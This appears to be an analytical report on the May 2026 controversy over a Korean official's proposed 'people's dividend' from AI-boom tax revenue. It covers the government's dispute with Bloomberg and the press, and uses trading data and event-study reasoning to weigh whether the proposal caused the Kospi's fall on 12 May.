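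President Lee made this less clear the next day. On X, he shared a news report about the opposition lawmaker Park Su-young, who had called the proposal a scheme for distributing corporate profits. Lee wrote that some outlets had edited Kim's remarks to produce "malicious fake news". He said Kim had spoken of reviewing a plan to distribute excess tax revenue from the AI industry's excess profits. *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom’s Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits* (Sung, 2026) also quotes Lee asking why such reports kept appearing after Kim had "kindly explained" what he meant.

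Translations differ on who was reviewing the plan. In Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), Lee says that "the government is reviewing a plan", which would contradict his own office's notice. Sung has "a review of a plan", and *South Korea President Lee Rejects 'Fake News' Over AI Dividend Remarks*, from the Indian news agency ANI, starts the phrase with "Reviewing" and gives no subject. Lee was paraphrasing Kim, who had not said that a review was under way, so the translator probably added the words "the government".

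Even in the milder translation, Lee rejected only one version of the dividend. He described the tax-revenue version without rejecting it, rather than repeating that the dividend was not government policy. As Korea Economic Daily pointed out, his office had called the matter personal, but his intervention made it part of a broader policy debate.

### The denial of a review

On 14 May the presidential office denied a media report that it had ordered a review of how to use the extra tax revenue from the chip boom. Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae Says Report on Using Semiconductor Windfall Tax Revenue* (2026) quotes an official as saying it is "not true" that anyone ordered a review, but also that the government continuously discusses tax revenue and "the direction of fiscal investment". This denial does not rule out discussions about how to spend the extra revenue. The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa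 Dae denies any ongoing review on 'public dividends'* reports a broader denial, that no review was under way.

Discussion of the extra tax revenue was unsurprising. Slow Letter reported that day that tax revenue was likely to exceed the 2026 budget by 32 trillion won, after excesses of 61 trillion in 2021 and 53 trillion in 2022. Lee was also calling for more government spending. Financial News reported that observers expected the debate to continue after the local elections on 3 June.

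The ruling Democratic Party distanced itself from Kim without rejecting his idea. Its leader, Jung Chung-rae, told reporters on 13 May that the proposal was "premature" and that Kim had not discussed it with the party before posting. He compared it to opening a rice cooker too early and getting undercooked rice. Jung wanted academics to study the idea first, and then the public to reach a consensus before any law was passed. He objected to the timing and lack of preparation, which would have done little to reassure shareholders who disliked the dividend itself.

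Other ruling-party figures did not rule out the idea either. The chief spokesperson, Kang Jun-hyun, said on 14 May that the party could discuss it in future. The lawmaker Jin Sung-jun told a radio programme the same day that AI could bring certain companies large excess profits and widen the wealth gap, and that dealing with this was "a major task". His comments came on the day the presidential office wrote to Bloomberg to insist that Kim's proposal had nothing to do with taking company profits.

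### The letter to Bloomberg

The office sent the letter on Thursday 14 May, according to The Korea Herald's *Cheong Wa Dae protests Bloomberg’s ‘citizen dividend’ report*. Some reports give 15 May, the day officials told the press about it. In the letter, the office expressed "serious concern" and said that Kim had never called for a windfall tax, a redistribution of corporate profits or a direct transfer of private earnings. It demanded a correction and an official apology.

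The office also objected that Bloomberg's reports and editorials made Kim appear to be "belatedly clarifying" his position. The objection was reasonable, because the post had included the condition about excess tax revenue from the beginning and Kim had not changed his mind. But he seems to have explained the condition only after the market had started to fall on 12 May, which was late for people trading that day.

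In Asia Business Daily's translation of the letter, the office also wrote that Bloomberg's "inaccurate framing has caused market confusion and negatively impacted investor sentiment". Financial News' *PPP Slams Blue House Over Bloomberg News Complaint* (2026) summarises the complaint more strongly, as saying that Bloomberg's report ultimately hurt the stock indices.

By formally protesting about investor sentiment, the office in effect conceded that investors' beliefs about the dividend had moved prices, since a fall in sentiment that led nobody to sell would hardly be worth a protest. Some in the ruling party, however, denied that the post had any effect on the market. One could hold that Kim's words did no damage and Bloomberg's account of them did. But that would explain the plunge only if Bloomberg's first report reached traders before 10 a.m., and its exact time is unknown.

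The office's concession that a wrong idea of the dividend upset investors is poor evidence of what happened. The office had no special knowledge of why foreign funds sold, and anyone demanding an apology has a reason to claim harm. But after making this concession to Bloomberg, the office could not consistently say later that the dividend had nothing to do with the fall.

### What Bloomberg corrected

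Bloomberg had not responded publicly by 15 May, but it had issued a correction by 21 May. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*, Bloomberg clarified that Kim had proposed using "excess tax revenue generated from AI profits". It also included the presidential office's position that the proposal was Kim's personal opinion and not government policy.

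These two points match two faults in the headline that Asia Business Daily attributes to Bloomberg's original story, "South Korea Proposes National Dividend Using AI Profits". The headline gave the wrong source for the money, and it turned one official's essay into a proposal by the country. (The English headlines listed by Best Practice AI credit the idea to a "policymaker", so the second fault may have come from translation.)

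Bloomberg does not appear to have withdrawn its claim that the post contributed to the fall in shares. Asia Business Daily mentions the claim in its article on the correction but reports no retraction. Lee's post on X that day, as quoted there, mentions only the difference between a dividend from excess profits and one from excess tax revenue. If Bloomberg had retracted the claim or given the apology his office had demanded, Lee would have had good reason to publicise it.

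The correction came too late to matter much to traders, as the Kospi had recovered its 12 May loss more than a week earlier. By the early hours of 13 May, Bloomberg's story already used the phrase "taxes on AI profits" and included Kim's explanation. The corrected wording is better because it can't be taken to mean a new tax.

### Was the first reading fair?

Bloomberg's first reading was wrong, but Kim's post was easy to misread. Yoon and Jeon note that he used "excess tax revenue" and "excess profit" interchangeably in more than 7,000 characters. A careful reader would have given more weight to his statement that there could be no dividend without excess tax revenue, but a journalist with minutes to write a headline would more likely have noticed his repeated references to returning excess profits to citizens.

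Korean journalists, who needed no translation, also differed in how they described the proposal. The Korea Herald described it as a way to share tax revenue. The Korea Times referred to profits in its headline, *Top policy aide floats 'national dividends' to share AI profits with public*, but to tax revenue in the text. Financial News published an article at 3:20 p.m. on 12 May, most likely after Kim had clarified his remarks. Its headline referred to returning "part of the profits to all citizens", but the text explained that the money would come from excess tax revenue.

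Lee Byung-tae, an honorary professor at the university KAIST and vice chairman of a presidential committee on regulation, also took the proposal to be about profits. He said a government could not push companies to respect their shareholders while also trying to decide how corporate profits should be used. Because someone that close to the government read the post this way, the reading is hard to blame on foreign reporters or malice.

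Kim's comparison with Norway made the misreading easier. Kim used Norway to show how a country can save a windfall under fixed rules, so Jang Dong-hyuk, the leader of the opposition People Power Party, went too far in citing it as proof of Kim's "true intent". But Norway fills its fund partly through a special tax on oil companies' profits, so an investor who knew this could reasonably have wondered whether Kim had a similar tax in mind.

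President Lee's accusation that outlets had edited Kim's remarks is therefore only partly fair. Kim did write about excess profits, and the outlets that quoted those lines did not fabricate them. They were at fault for leaving out his condition about tax revenue, especially once Kim had explained it. The accusation fits a Chosun Ilbo editorial better. According to Slow Letter, the editorial said that taking corporate profits through "national dividends" instead of taxes would border on violence. Kim had not proposed this, and he had told one of the newspaper's own reporters that he wanted to use only surplus revenue.

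One objection remains after the clarification. Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, called the concept of excess profits dangerous because someone would have to decide which profits are normal, and Lee still used the phrase in his correction. But a plan limited to excess tax revenue wouldn't require that decision, because officials would compare tax receipts with the budget rather than judge companies' earnings. Han's concern is therefore more about what talk of excess profits could lead to than about the plan itself.

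### The charge of pressure on the press

The opposition also criticised the government for its letter to Bloomberg. Jang said on 16 May that the real victims were the investors who lost money, and that South Korean media were deleting articles "at President Lee's slightest remark". Park Choong-kwon, a spokesperson for the party's election campaign, said the government had silenced the domestic press and was now demanding apologies from foreign outlets. He called the distinction between excess profits and excess tax revenue "a petty word game". The lawmaker Na Kyung-won argued that the administration itself was responsible for the market confusion, according to The Korea Herald's *Opposition blasts Lee's office for pressuring Bloomberg*.

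The Democratic Party replied that correcting factual errors is a government's "obvious duty". Its deputy spokesperson, Lee Ju-hee, added that asking for corrections helps to "resolve economic uncertainty", according to the Asia Business Daily article *Democratic Party*.

The Democratic Party has the better case on the letter itself. Governments often ask news organisations to correct mistakes, Bloomberg had made one, and the reports of the letter mention no threat. The demand for an apology was heavy-handed, given how much Kim had done to cause the confusion, but a large American news company could easily have refused. The distinction Park called a "word game" is also worth a great deal of money to the shareholders he was defending.

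The opposition's complaint is stronger about the domestic press. ANI, citing The Korea Herald, reports that an outlet took down one of the disputed articles after Lee drew attention to it on social media. Lee had earlier warned that spreading fake news about state affairs could be a serious crime. The article he shared on 13 May was about Park Su-young's criticism. Park's claim was wrong, but it was legitimate to report that he had made it. If this is the article that was taken down, then three weeks before an election the outlet may have removed an accurate report of what an opposition politician had said.

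On 21 May, Lee called Bloomberg's correction "dignified and admirable" and contrasted it with Korean outlets that, he said, deliberately distort the news and refuse to correct it. A week earlier, Slow Letter had complained that the argument over wording was crowding out the more useful one about how to spend the money. Lee's continued attacks on the media prolonged the argument over wording.

### Clarification or retreat?

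The official statements covered two matters, where the money would come from and whether the government was considering the idea.

| Date | Speaker | Source of the money | Status of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Kim | Excess tax revenue, no new tax | |
| 12 May | Presidential office | | Personal opinion, no internal review |
| 13 May | President Lee | Excess tax revenue | "Reviewing a plan", with no clear reviewer |
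| 14 May | Presidential office, to the press | | No review ordered, but tax revenue under constant discussion |
| 14 May | Presidential office, to Bloomberg | Tax revenue, not company profits | Kim's personal post |
| 21 May | President Lee | Excess tax revenue | |

The government's statements about funding clarified the proposal. Kim, Lee and the office gave the same answer throughout, and it matches the condition in the original post.

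The office retreated slightly on the status of the idea. Kim had written that how to use record excess tax revenue was a design issue the country should naturally consider, but three days later his colleagues were denying that anyone had ordered a review of it. The coming election gave them an obvious reason to do so. Still, Lee defended the tax-revenue version in public, his party called it premature rather than wrong, and the office kept the use of tax revenue under discussion. Investors had good reason to think a windfall tax less likely than it had seemed on the morning of 12 May, but not to conclude that the people's dividend had been abandoned.

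### How the market responded to the corrected version

If a misreading alone caused the fall, shares should have recovered once Kim cleared it up. They regained only part of their losses that day, nearly all of it by 1:30 p.m., and Kim had probably spoken by then.

The office's defenders could plausibly answer that explanations spread more slowly than alarming headlines, or that some investors did not trust an official under pressure to calm the market. But if Kim had spoken by then, about 45% of the loss still remained at the close after his explanation, so either the doubts persisted or something besides the misreading was keeping prices down.

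The market's behaviour on Wednesday 13 May better supports the office's account. Lee's post describing a plan to distribute excess tax revenue was public by 1:31 p.m., about two hours before the close, and the Kospi still ended the day at a record. Investors who objected to the dividend in any form had a new reason to sell that afternoon, because the president himself was now defending it. One record close is weak evidence, since good news about chips could have outweighed their worries, but it is what one would expect if shareholders cared mainly about the companies' profits and not much about how the government spent tax the companies already owed.

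## The view that other forces moved the market, and what the trading data show

Korean brokers attributed the market's fall on 12 May to several factors other than Kim's Facebook post. They said shares had risen too fast, foreigners were already selling, US inflation figures were due that night, and the war between the United States and Iran was keeping oil expensive. Many also cited Kim's remarks. In *김용범 정책실장 'AI 세수 환원' 언급에, '팔천피' 눈앞서 급락*, 김 (2026) reports that securities firms blamed a combination of overheated chip stocks, the Middle East, inflation worries and policy uncertainty. The ruling party went further and denied that the post had caused the fall.

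### Selling near 8,000

Kang Jin-hyuk of Shinhan Investment & Securities said chipmakers and carmakers had pushed the index close to 8,000 before "a sudden wave of selling emerged after 10 a.m." In the remarks Financial News quotes, he did not say what caused the selling. Other brokers told Seo that the market was cooling after overheating, as investors took profits and funds rebalanced.

Rebalancing can lead investors to sell very large amounts of stock even when they think nothing is wrong. A global fund might want 5% of its money in Korea. If its Korean shares rise 85.6%, as the Kospi did between the start of the year and 11 May, and its other holdings stay flat, Korea grows to 8.9% of the fund. To get back to 5%, the managers have to sell about 44% of their Korean shares.

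Profit-taking is a weak explanation because it fits any fall that follows a rise. A warning from Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities is more useful because Financial News published it before the outcome was known, in a morning report that showed the index still up 1.28%. Han said the Kospi had jumped 18.5% in five trading days and that the rise was becoming a burden. She also thought individual investors might push chip shares higher still, so she was not forecasting a plunge.

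The Kospi also tended to fall back near round numbers. On 7 May it crossed 7,500 for the first time, turned down about 20 minutes after the opening as foreigners took profits, and was 2.5% below its peak by 10:40 a.m., according to Financial News (2026). On 12 May it stopped a third of a point short of 8,000. Two days later it touched 7,991 at around 10:38 a.m. and quickly dropped below 7,900, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Comes Close to 8,000 on Retail Buying, Ends at 7,981.41* (2026). On 15 May it passed 8,000 and then fell sharply.

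This pattern favours profit-taking over the other explanations, because profit-taking could explain why the market turned where it did. It explains the size of the fall less well, since the 7.2% drop from peak to low on 12 May was almost three times the early drop on 7 May.

### Inflation, bond yields and the war

Yang Ji-hwan, head of research at Daishin Securities, told Seo that stalled talks between the United States and Iran and a surge in American and Japanese bond yields had made investors less willing to take risks. President Trump had said the ceasefire was on "life support", and Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, was at about $105 a barrel, up from roughly $70 before the war, according to Associated Press' *Asian shares trade mixed after Wall Street rally despite Iran war worries* (2026).

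But the same objection applies to these worries as to the post. Investors knew about them before trading began, and the Kospi still opened 1.68% higher. Oil rose less than 1% in the trading that the Associated Press reported. Japanese shares rose that day, even though Japanese bond yields were among Yang's reasons for selling Korean shares.

The US inflation figures came out after the Seoul market had closed, so they could have caused Tuesday's fall only if investors were nervous about them beforehand. US consumer prices were up 3.8% on the year, 0.1 percentage points above forecasts, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Expected to Open Lower* (2026). The Kospi opened 1.69% down on 13 May and then climbed to a record close. If fear of a bad figure had caused Tuesday's fall, the market would probably have reacted worse to the figure itself.

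### Foreign selling from 7 to 19 May

Foreigners had been selling heavily since 7 May, the day after the Kospi first reached 7,000. The next table compares their net selling on the main board with the index. The 8 May figure is the total for 7 to 18 May minus the figures for the other days. The last row gives figures as of 2:10 p.m., as reported by Park (2026) in *KOSPI Swings Wildly on Foreign Investors' 4 Trillion Won Sell-Off*.

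| Session | Foreign net selling, trillion won | Change in the Kospi |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | more than 7 | +1.4% |
| 8 May | about 3 | +0.1% |
| 11 May | 3.9 | +4.3% |
| 12 May | 5.6 | −2.3% |
| 13 May | 3.8 | +2.6% |
| 14 May | 2.2 | +1.8% |
| 15 May | 6.3 | −6.1% |
| 18 May | 3.7 | +0.3% |
| 19 May, 2:10 p.m. | 4.8 | −3.5% |

Foreign selling began before Kim's post, as the brokers said. It also slowed afterwards, to an average of 3 trillion won over the next two sessions, which is evidence against the idea that the post drove foreigners out of the country. But foreign selling can't be the whole explanation either, because the index rose in six of the eight full sessions.

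Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for about 32 trillion won of the 35.7 trillion that foreigners sold in those eight sessions, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Seen at 590,000 Won" Foreign Investors Dump 35 Trillion Won* (2026). That is roughly 90%, about twice the two companies' weight in the index. Fear of a tax on chipmakers could explain this concentration, but so could funds trimming the holdings that had grown most, which they had a reason to do before the post. Checking whether the chipmakers' share of the selling jumped on 12 May would require a daily breakdown of the eight-session total.

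By 15 May foreigners had sold a net 98.2 trillion won of Kospi shares since the start of the year, more than double the previous full-year record of 43.5 trillion won, set in 2008. The experts in Financial News' *KOSPI Seen Reaching 10,000, But Foreign Investors Have Sold 100 Trillion Won* (2026) gave two explanations, neither involving the dividend. Most attributed the selling to rebalancing, while a more cautious group thought it was too fast for that and pointed to interest rates.

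### The ruling party's denial

On 14 May Kang Jun-hyun, chief spokesperson of the Democratic Party, called it "utterly absurd" to say Kim's remarks had made the Kospi plunge. He argued that Kim had shared a personal view about excess tax revenue and had not proposed distributing private profits, according to Financial News' *Ruling Party Says, "It Makes No Sense"* (2026). Ahn Do-geol, a Democratic lawmaker on the parliamentary finance committee, defended the proposal in much the same way.

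That defends the proposal well, but it is a poor argument about the market, because investors can sell over something an official did not mean. The presidential office made that complaint to Bloomberg the same day. One ruling-party official was less certain than Kang, telling Asia Business Daily that a single word from a senior aide could be taken as a policy signal and make the market more volatile.

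The newspaper itself gave better reasons for doubt. It noted that the market had risen first, and reported that many analysts thought a combination of causes was a more natural explanation than the post alone.

### How an event study works

Economists usually approach a question like this with an event study. They use earlier trading, often several months of it, to measure how a share normally moves with the market. They then predict the share's return on the day of the news and subtract the prediction from what actually happened:

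*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. A share with a β of 1.5 tends to fall 3% when the market falls 2%. In the simplest version, α is 0 and β is 1, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's.

If Samsung and SK Hynix make up 44% of the Kospi, subtracting the Kospi's return from theirs removes much of the effect being measured. Suppose a tax scare lowers both companies' share prices by 5% and leaves every other share unchanged. The Kospi falls 2.2%, so this subtraction gives the chipmakers an abnormal return of −2.8% when the true effect is −5%.

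A better comparison is between the two companies and the rest of the market. On 12 May the two fell about 2.33% on average, and the other companies fell about 2.26%. The two companies made up 44% of the index, so they accounted for 1.03 percentage points of its 2.29% fall. Dividing the remaining 1.26 points by the other companies' 56% weight gives their fall of about 2.26%.

| | Change on 12 May | Minus the Kospi | Minus the rest of the market |
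|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | −2.28% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| SK Hynix | −2.39% | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Securities firms | −6.25% | −3.96 | −3.99 |
| Construction | −5.00% | −2.71 | −2.74 |

The chipmakers' abnormal returns are practically zero. The two companies and the index fell by nearly the same amount, so the companies' exact weight in the index hardly affects the estimated return for the rest of the market. That estimate is about −2.3% at a weight of either 40% or 50%.

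If fear of a tax on chipmakers had caused the closing loss by driving down only the two chipmakers' shares, those shares would have had to fall 5.2%. They fell less than half that much, while builders and securities firms fell more than twice as much as the chipmakers. The Kosdaq, which includes neither chipmaker, lost 2.32%.

### The same test from 9:55 a.m.

A full-day comparison includes the hour before the plunge. The builders, for example, had already lost 2% while the index was still up. Financial News' morning figures allow a comparison starting at 9:55 a.m., just before the heavy selling, and Lim's figures give prices at 1:30 p.m.

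| | 9:55 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. | 9:55 a.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| Kospi | −3.7% | −3.5% |
| Samsung Electronics | −3.9% | −2.5% |
| SK Hynix | −3.3% | −5.0% |
| Hyundai Motor | −6.5% | −5.0% |
| Securities firms | −5.4% | −4.6% |
| Construction | −3.6% | −3.1% |
| Telecommunications | −2.7% | −1.5% |

The result is much the same. By 1:30 p.m. the two chipmakers had fallen about as much as the Kospi, one slightly more and the other slightly less, while Hyundai Motor had fallen far more than either. Telecommunications, the day's best sector, also fell during these hours. The builders no longer stand out in this period, so their 5% loss for the day is weaker evidence than it first appears.

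Falls in securities firms' shares should also be interpreted with some caution. These firms earn more when share prices and trading volumes are high, so their shares tend to fall sharply when the market drops, whatever the cause.

The two chipmakers' shares moved in opposite directions in the last two hours of trading. A windfall tax would have hit both, so something specific to one company must have affected prices. One possible cause is Samsung's pay talks, which were due to resume that day. Later that week, Kim Byung-yeon of NH Investment & Securities named the strike threat as one reason for poor sentiment.

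### Could the tax scare still have caused it?

Whether investors understood Kim correctly or misread him, the danger was to the chipmakers' profits, so in either case these figures are evidence against a simple tax scare, though they don't rule one out.

Investors worried about only two companies may have pushed down the shares of hundreds. A foreign fund nervous about Samsung can cut its exposure by selling a basket of Korean shares, and basket orders made up a large part of the day's net selling. Investors who had borrowed to buy Samsung might also have sold other holdings to raise cash.

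The chipmakers might also have beaten the market if Kim had written nothing. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip shares, had risen 2.59% overnight, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end up but fall short of 42,000 points*. If that rise would otherwise have lifted Samsung and SK Hynix 2% above other Korean shares, then only matching those shares would amount to a 2% loss. Measuring from 9:55 a.m. reduces this problem, because prices had already had almost an hour to reflect the American news.

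The correction also depends on β, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. Samsung and SK Hynix had risen much faster than the Kospi in May, and shares like that often fall faster too. If their β against the rest of the market were 1.3, they should have lost about 2.9% on 12 May. They lost less than that, so the corrected result would be mildly positive. The β of 1.3 is only an illustration, but it shows that the corrected result could be positive or negative.

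Investors may also have feared more than a tax on chips. The opposition described the government as hostile to profits in general, which would have been bad for builders and carmakers too. This fear fits the breadth of the losses better than fear of a chip tax does, though the record close on 13 May is still evidence against it.

One day of trading is also too little data to distinguish a reaction to the proposal from noise. On 13 May SK Hynix beat the Kospi by 5 percentage points. Asia Business Daily links the buying to news that Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, had boarded the president's plane to Beijing. If a move of that size can coincide with news about an executive's travel, an abnormal return of one or two points could easily be noise. Researchers normally reduce this problem by averaging over many companies or events, but here there were only two companies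 and one event.

### Taiwan, Japan and American chip shares

A shock to all of Korea affects both the benchmark and the shares under study, so the natural next step is to compare Korea with other countries.

Taiwan's market is the closest match to South Korea's because it also depends on a single industry, with the chipmaker TSMC accounting for over 40% of total value. On 12 May Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, rose 0.26% and TSMC rose 0.89%. Japan's Nikkei 225 gained 0.52%, according to Central News Agency's *AI Theme Drives Overall Market Up, Japanese Stocks Close Higher* (2026). The Kospi did about 2.6 percentage points worse than the Taiex and 2.8 points worse than the Nikkei.

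Japan and Taiwan faced the same news about Iran, oil and US inflation, but their markets rose. This is the best evidence that something particular to Korea also moved its market. Foreigners were net sellers in Taiwan too, but their sales came to about 2% of turnover there, compared with roughly 8% in Seoul.

Kim may not have caused Tuesday's fall. The Kospi had gained 4.32% on Monday, and a market that has risen that quickly has more room to fall. Even after Tuesday's loss, the index was 1.9% above Friday's close.

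Both markets reversed direction on 13 May. *Taiwan Stock Market Falls 523 Points, Closes at 41374 Points* (Chang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's index fell 523.82 points, or about 1.25%, with TSMC responsible for more than half of the loss. The Kospi rose 2.63% that day. Over the two days, Taiwan's index lost 1% and the Kospi gained 0.3%, more than recovering Tuesday's loss. This recovery is consistent with investors correcting a misunderstanding, but also with a burst of profit-taking that went too far. It does not fit a lasting rise in the perceived risk of a tax, unless good news hid the effect.

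American chip shares fell sharply between those two Asian sessions. Intel lost 6.8% and Micron, which competes with the Korean memory makers, lost 3.6%, according to the Associated Press' *Asian shares trade mixed as AI excitement fades and war worries continue* (2026). TMGM's *Three Forces Trigger Sharp Chip Selloff*, a broker's market note, reports that the Philadelphia index fell nearly 7% at its worst and closed down more than 3%. It attributes the fall to inflation, Iran and profit-taking after a rise of more than 60% since January.

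The chip sell-off in New York cannot have caused the Korean one, because New York opened after Seoul had closed. But it makes the brokers' explanation more believable, since investors elsewhere sold chip shares within hours for reasons unrelated to Korean taxes.

Associated Press changed its explanation for the fall within a day. When the Kospi was down 1.2% on Tuesday, it reported that analysts were blaming too much reliance on "fraying AI hopes", though it also quoted Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management on a coming "political redistribution phase of the AI boom". A day later it wrote that the index had sunk after a senior official suggested redistributing windfall profits, but it gave no new trading evidence for the change.

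### The other large falls in May

The Kospi had a much worse day on 15 May, three days after Kim's post reached the market. It climbed to 8,046.78 before closing at 7,493.18, down 6.12%. The Korea Times' *KOSPI tops 8,000 intraday* (2026) reports that analysts blamed overheating and continued foreign selling. Every sector ended lower, according to Asia Business Daily's *Is It the “8,000-Point Curse”?* (2026).

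Other markets also fell on 15 May. Chan (2026) reported in *Asian stocks are lower after South Korea's Kospi hits records* that Tokyo was down 1.2% and Hong Kong 0.9% when the Kospi was down 3.2%. So the fall that day had a regional element that the fall on 12 May lacked. But the Kospi had already fallen much further than the other two markets, and its loss then nearly doubled without any new proposal to share out the AI boom's gains.

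On 18 May the index fell more than 5% early in the session, triggering a trading curb at about 9:19 a.m., but closed up 0.31%, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Holds Above 7,500 as Foreign Investors and Retail Traders Battle* (2026). The next day it fell as much as 4.98%. WOKV, an American broadcaster, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were following overnight losses in US technology shares. Park again quotes Kang Jin-hyuk, who this time blamed the Middle East and foreign selling.

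The Kospi fell about 5% or more at some point on four of the six trading days from 12 to 19 May, and Kim's post was new on only one of those days.

Options prices suggest that such swings had become ordinary. The VKOSPI, which measures the volatility traders expect, reached 70.1 on 12 May, against a long-run average of 17 or 18. According to Asia Business Daily, a level in the 70s implies daily moves of around 4% in either direction. Tuesday's plunge itself raised the index, so the year's average, in the 50s, is a fairer baseline.

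A VKOSPI of 50 implies a typical daily move of a little over 3%. If returns followed a bell curve, the Kospi would then close at least 2.3% lower on nearly one day in four, and would fall 5.1% at some point in the session on perhaps one day in ten. Both frequencies are probably somewhat too high, because option prices tend to overstate future volatility. Still, the 2.3% closing loss on 12 May was unremarkable for that spring, and the 5.1% intraday fall was unusual but not extraordinary.

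This removes one argument for blaming Kim, which is that a 5% drop must have had an equally striking cause. The post could still have started the fall, because a careless remark can do that in such a nervous market, as can the index reaching a round number.

### What a proper study would need

Nobody appears to have published a formal event study of 12 May, but Korean researchers have used a suitable method on ordinary dividend announcements. *배당 공정공시와 뉴스 공개에 따른 주식시장의 실시간 반응 연구* (이, 안 and colleagues, 2022) examined abnormal returns and the balance of buy and sell orders from each group of investors in the 21 minutes before and after each announcement, and did the same for the first news story that followed. This method could test the argument that delayed English headlines set off the selling on 12 May.

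An event's effect on the market is much easier to judge when it happens at a known time during trading. On 2 April the Kospi was up before a televised address by President Trump, down more than 2% after he promised further strikes on Iran, and closed 4.47% lower, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Trump Fallout' KOSPI Drops 4.47% to 5,200 Level*. Kim posted at night, so the same comparison can't be made for his post.

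Studying more events would also help. A master's thesis at Sogang University in Seoul, *북한의 군사도발 관련 위험이 국내 주식시장에 미치는 영향에 대한 연구* (2025), examined four North Korean military provocations, which, like Kim's post, could affect the whole country. Most of them had a statistically significant effect on share prices. A similar study of redistribution could pool Kim's post with later official statements about chip profits, and compare Korean shares with Taiwan's instead of the Kospi. It would also need to account for automatic trading, since one broker blamed a crash in June on funds that use borrowed money to magnify bets on single shares, rather than on foreign selling.

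## Whether talk of redistribution is a warning sign for shareholders

The trading on 12 May can't show whether Kim's post moved the Kospi, but shareholders still had to judge whether their shares are worth less when a powerful official talks about sharing out the gains of a boom. The Indian business newspaper Mint reportedly took the view that any talk of redistribution is a warning sign for investors. Others thought a people's dividend could be harmless to shareholders, or even good for them.

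### Reasons to worry

*Why the world's hottest stock market got derailed*, an article by Keown in the American financial weekly Barron's, makes a narrower claim than Mint's. Keown thought the mere idea of a windfall tax on AI was enough to frighten markets, and compared it with the taxes European countries imposed on oil companies in 2022. But Keown also told American investors not to worry about it yet, partly because Congress was very unlikely to pass such a tax. On that view, the danger to shareholders depends on the particular tax and how likely it is to become law, so talk alone is a poor guide.

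Carolane de Palmas, an analyst for the broker ActivTrades, was more concerned about the direction of Korean politics. In FXStreet's *Could Korea's social agenda cool the world's hottest market?*, de Palmas wrote that redistribution was moving from the political fringe into mainstream economic debate. This could be a turning point for investors, de Palmas argued, because they now had to ask whether the earnings of Samsung and SK Hynix might one day become a target. De Palmas still expected the market to do well, and noted that some Wall Street banks saw the Kospi reaching 10,000.

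The worry has some basis, because the discussion widened. Jung (2026) reports in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* that by mid-June several top policymakers, including President Lee, had suggested a debate on how to use companies' excess gains. A shareholder who accepted Kim's assurance about tax revenue in May could reasonably have felt less sure of it a month later.

Namuh Rhee, who chairs the Korean Corporate Governance Forum, a shareholders' rights group, said investors feared a retreat from market reforms, which is a separate worry from a chip tax. Korean shares have long been cheap compared with those of similar companies abroad. One common explanation for this "Korea discount" is that the families controlling the *chaebol*, the country's big conglomerates, could ignore other shareholders. The Washington Times (2026) reports that three rounds of rule changes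 have given those shareholders more power, and that experts consider the changes the real force behind the rally. If they are right, a retreat from reform could hurt every company in the index, not only chipmakers.

But Kim's post did not propose undoing any of these reforms. Investors would have had to infer from his language about profits that the government had become less committed to them, and its record offered evidence both for and against that conclusion.

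### The tax plan of August 2025

Korean investors had faced a real tax plan in the summer of 2025, when the finance ministry proposed higher taxes on investors and companies. The plan included the lower threshold for capital gains tax that Lee declined to drop outright that September. On Friday 1 August the Kospi fell 3.9%, its largest drop since Lee had taken office, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tax reform plan triggers dilemma between market momentum and fiscal expansion* (2025). The brokerage CLSA titled its report on the plan "Yikes, tax hikes". Citigroup cut its rating of Asian emerging-market shares from "overweight" to "neutral", so it no longer advised clients to hold more of them than a standard index does.

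The new threshold would have raised very little money. The ministry expected 200 billion won, which works out to about 8.5 million won ($6,000) for each of the roughly 23,600 people with holdings above the threshold. Small investors were still angry. Won Jai-hwan, who teaches business at Sogang University, explained that few of them would pay the tax, but many feared that large shareholders would sell at the end of the year to get under the threshold and push prices down.

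Investors had also hoped for a tax break on dividends, but the one proposed was less generous than they expected. Only about 350 listed companies, or 13%, would qualify. Part of the fall therefore reflected disappointment with the tax break. Choi (2025), in *Korean stocks tumble on tax reform letdown, trade uncertainty*, also attributes the fall to growing uncertainty about trade, so 3.9% is an upper limit on the effect of the tax plan unless good news that day was supporting share prices.

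The events after the fall are a better guide to whether to sell on such news than the fall itself. On the following Monday the ruling party's new leader told staff to draft alternatives to the threshold, and the next day the Kospi rose 1.6%. By the end of the year it was 35% above its close on 1 August, so an investor who had left Korea because of the August plan would have missed a large gain. In January 2026 a major reform changed dividend taxation to encourage companies to pay out more, according to Jones in *Explaining South Korea's Stock Market Boom*.

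The original plan may still have been harmful. The government softened its position, and demand for AI chips then lifted the market enough to hide almost any damage from taxes. Citigroup's strategists were probably about right. They said tax changes generally "do not impact markets for very long", but objected that these ones contradicted the government's campaign to raise share prices. They worried about what the taxes revealed about the government's intentions, much as Rhee had in May.

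The episode is good evidence that Korean shares can fall sharply when the government proposes to tax shareholders. It is weaker evidence for the view attributed to Mint, because Kim's idea, unlike the 2025 plan, would not take money from investors or companies.

### Could a dividend help shareholders?

Catherine Thorbecke, who writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, defended the instinct behind the proposal in a column carried by the Taipei Times. Thorbecke accepted that the proposal might be premature and that its timing was bad for chipmakers still proving how durable the boom is. But if AI brings both great wealth and heavy job losses, a dividend "would look cheap compared with the populist backlash", and people with a stake in the boom have less reason to want to stop it.

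By this argument, a dividend paid from existing tax works as insurance for shareholders. It costs them nothing, so it is worth having if it makes a harsher policy even slightly less likely. Suppose it lowers the chance of a permanent 10% levy on the chipmakers' profits from 20% to 15%. Their shares should then be worth about 0.5% more, or about $5 billion for Samsung, which had a market value of around $1 trillion in May.

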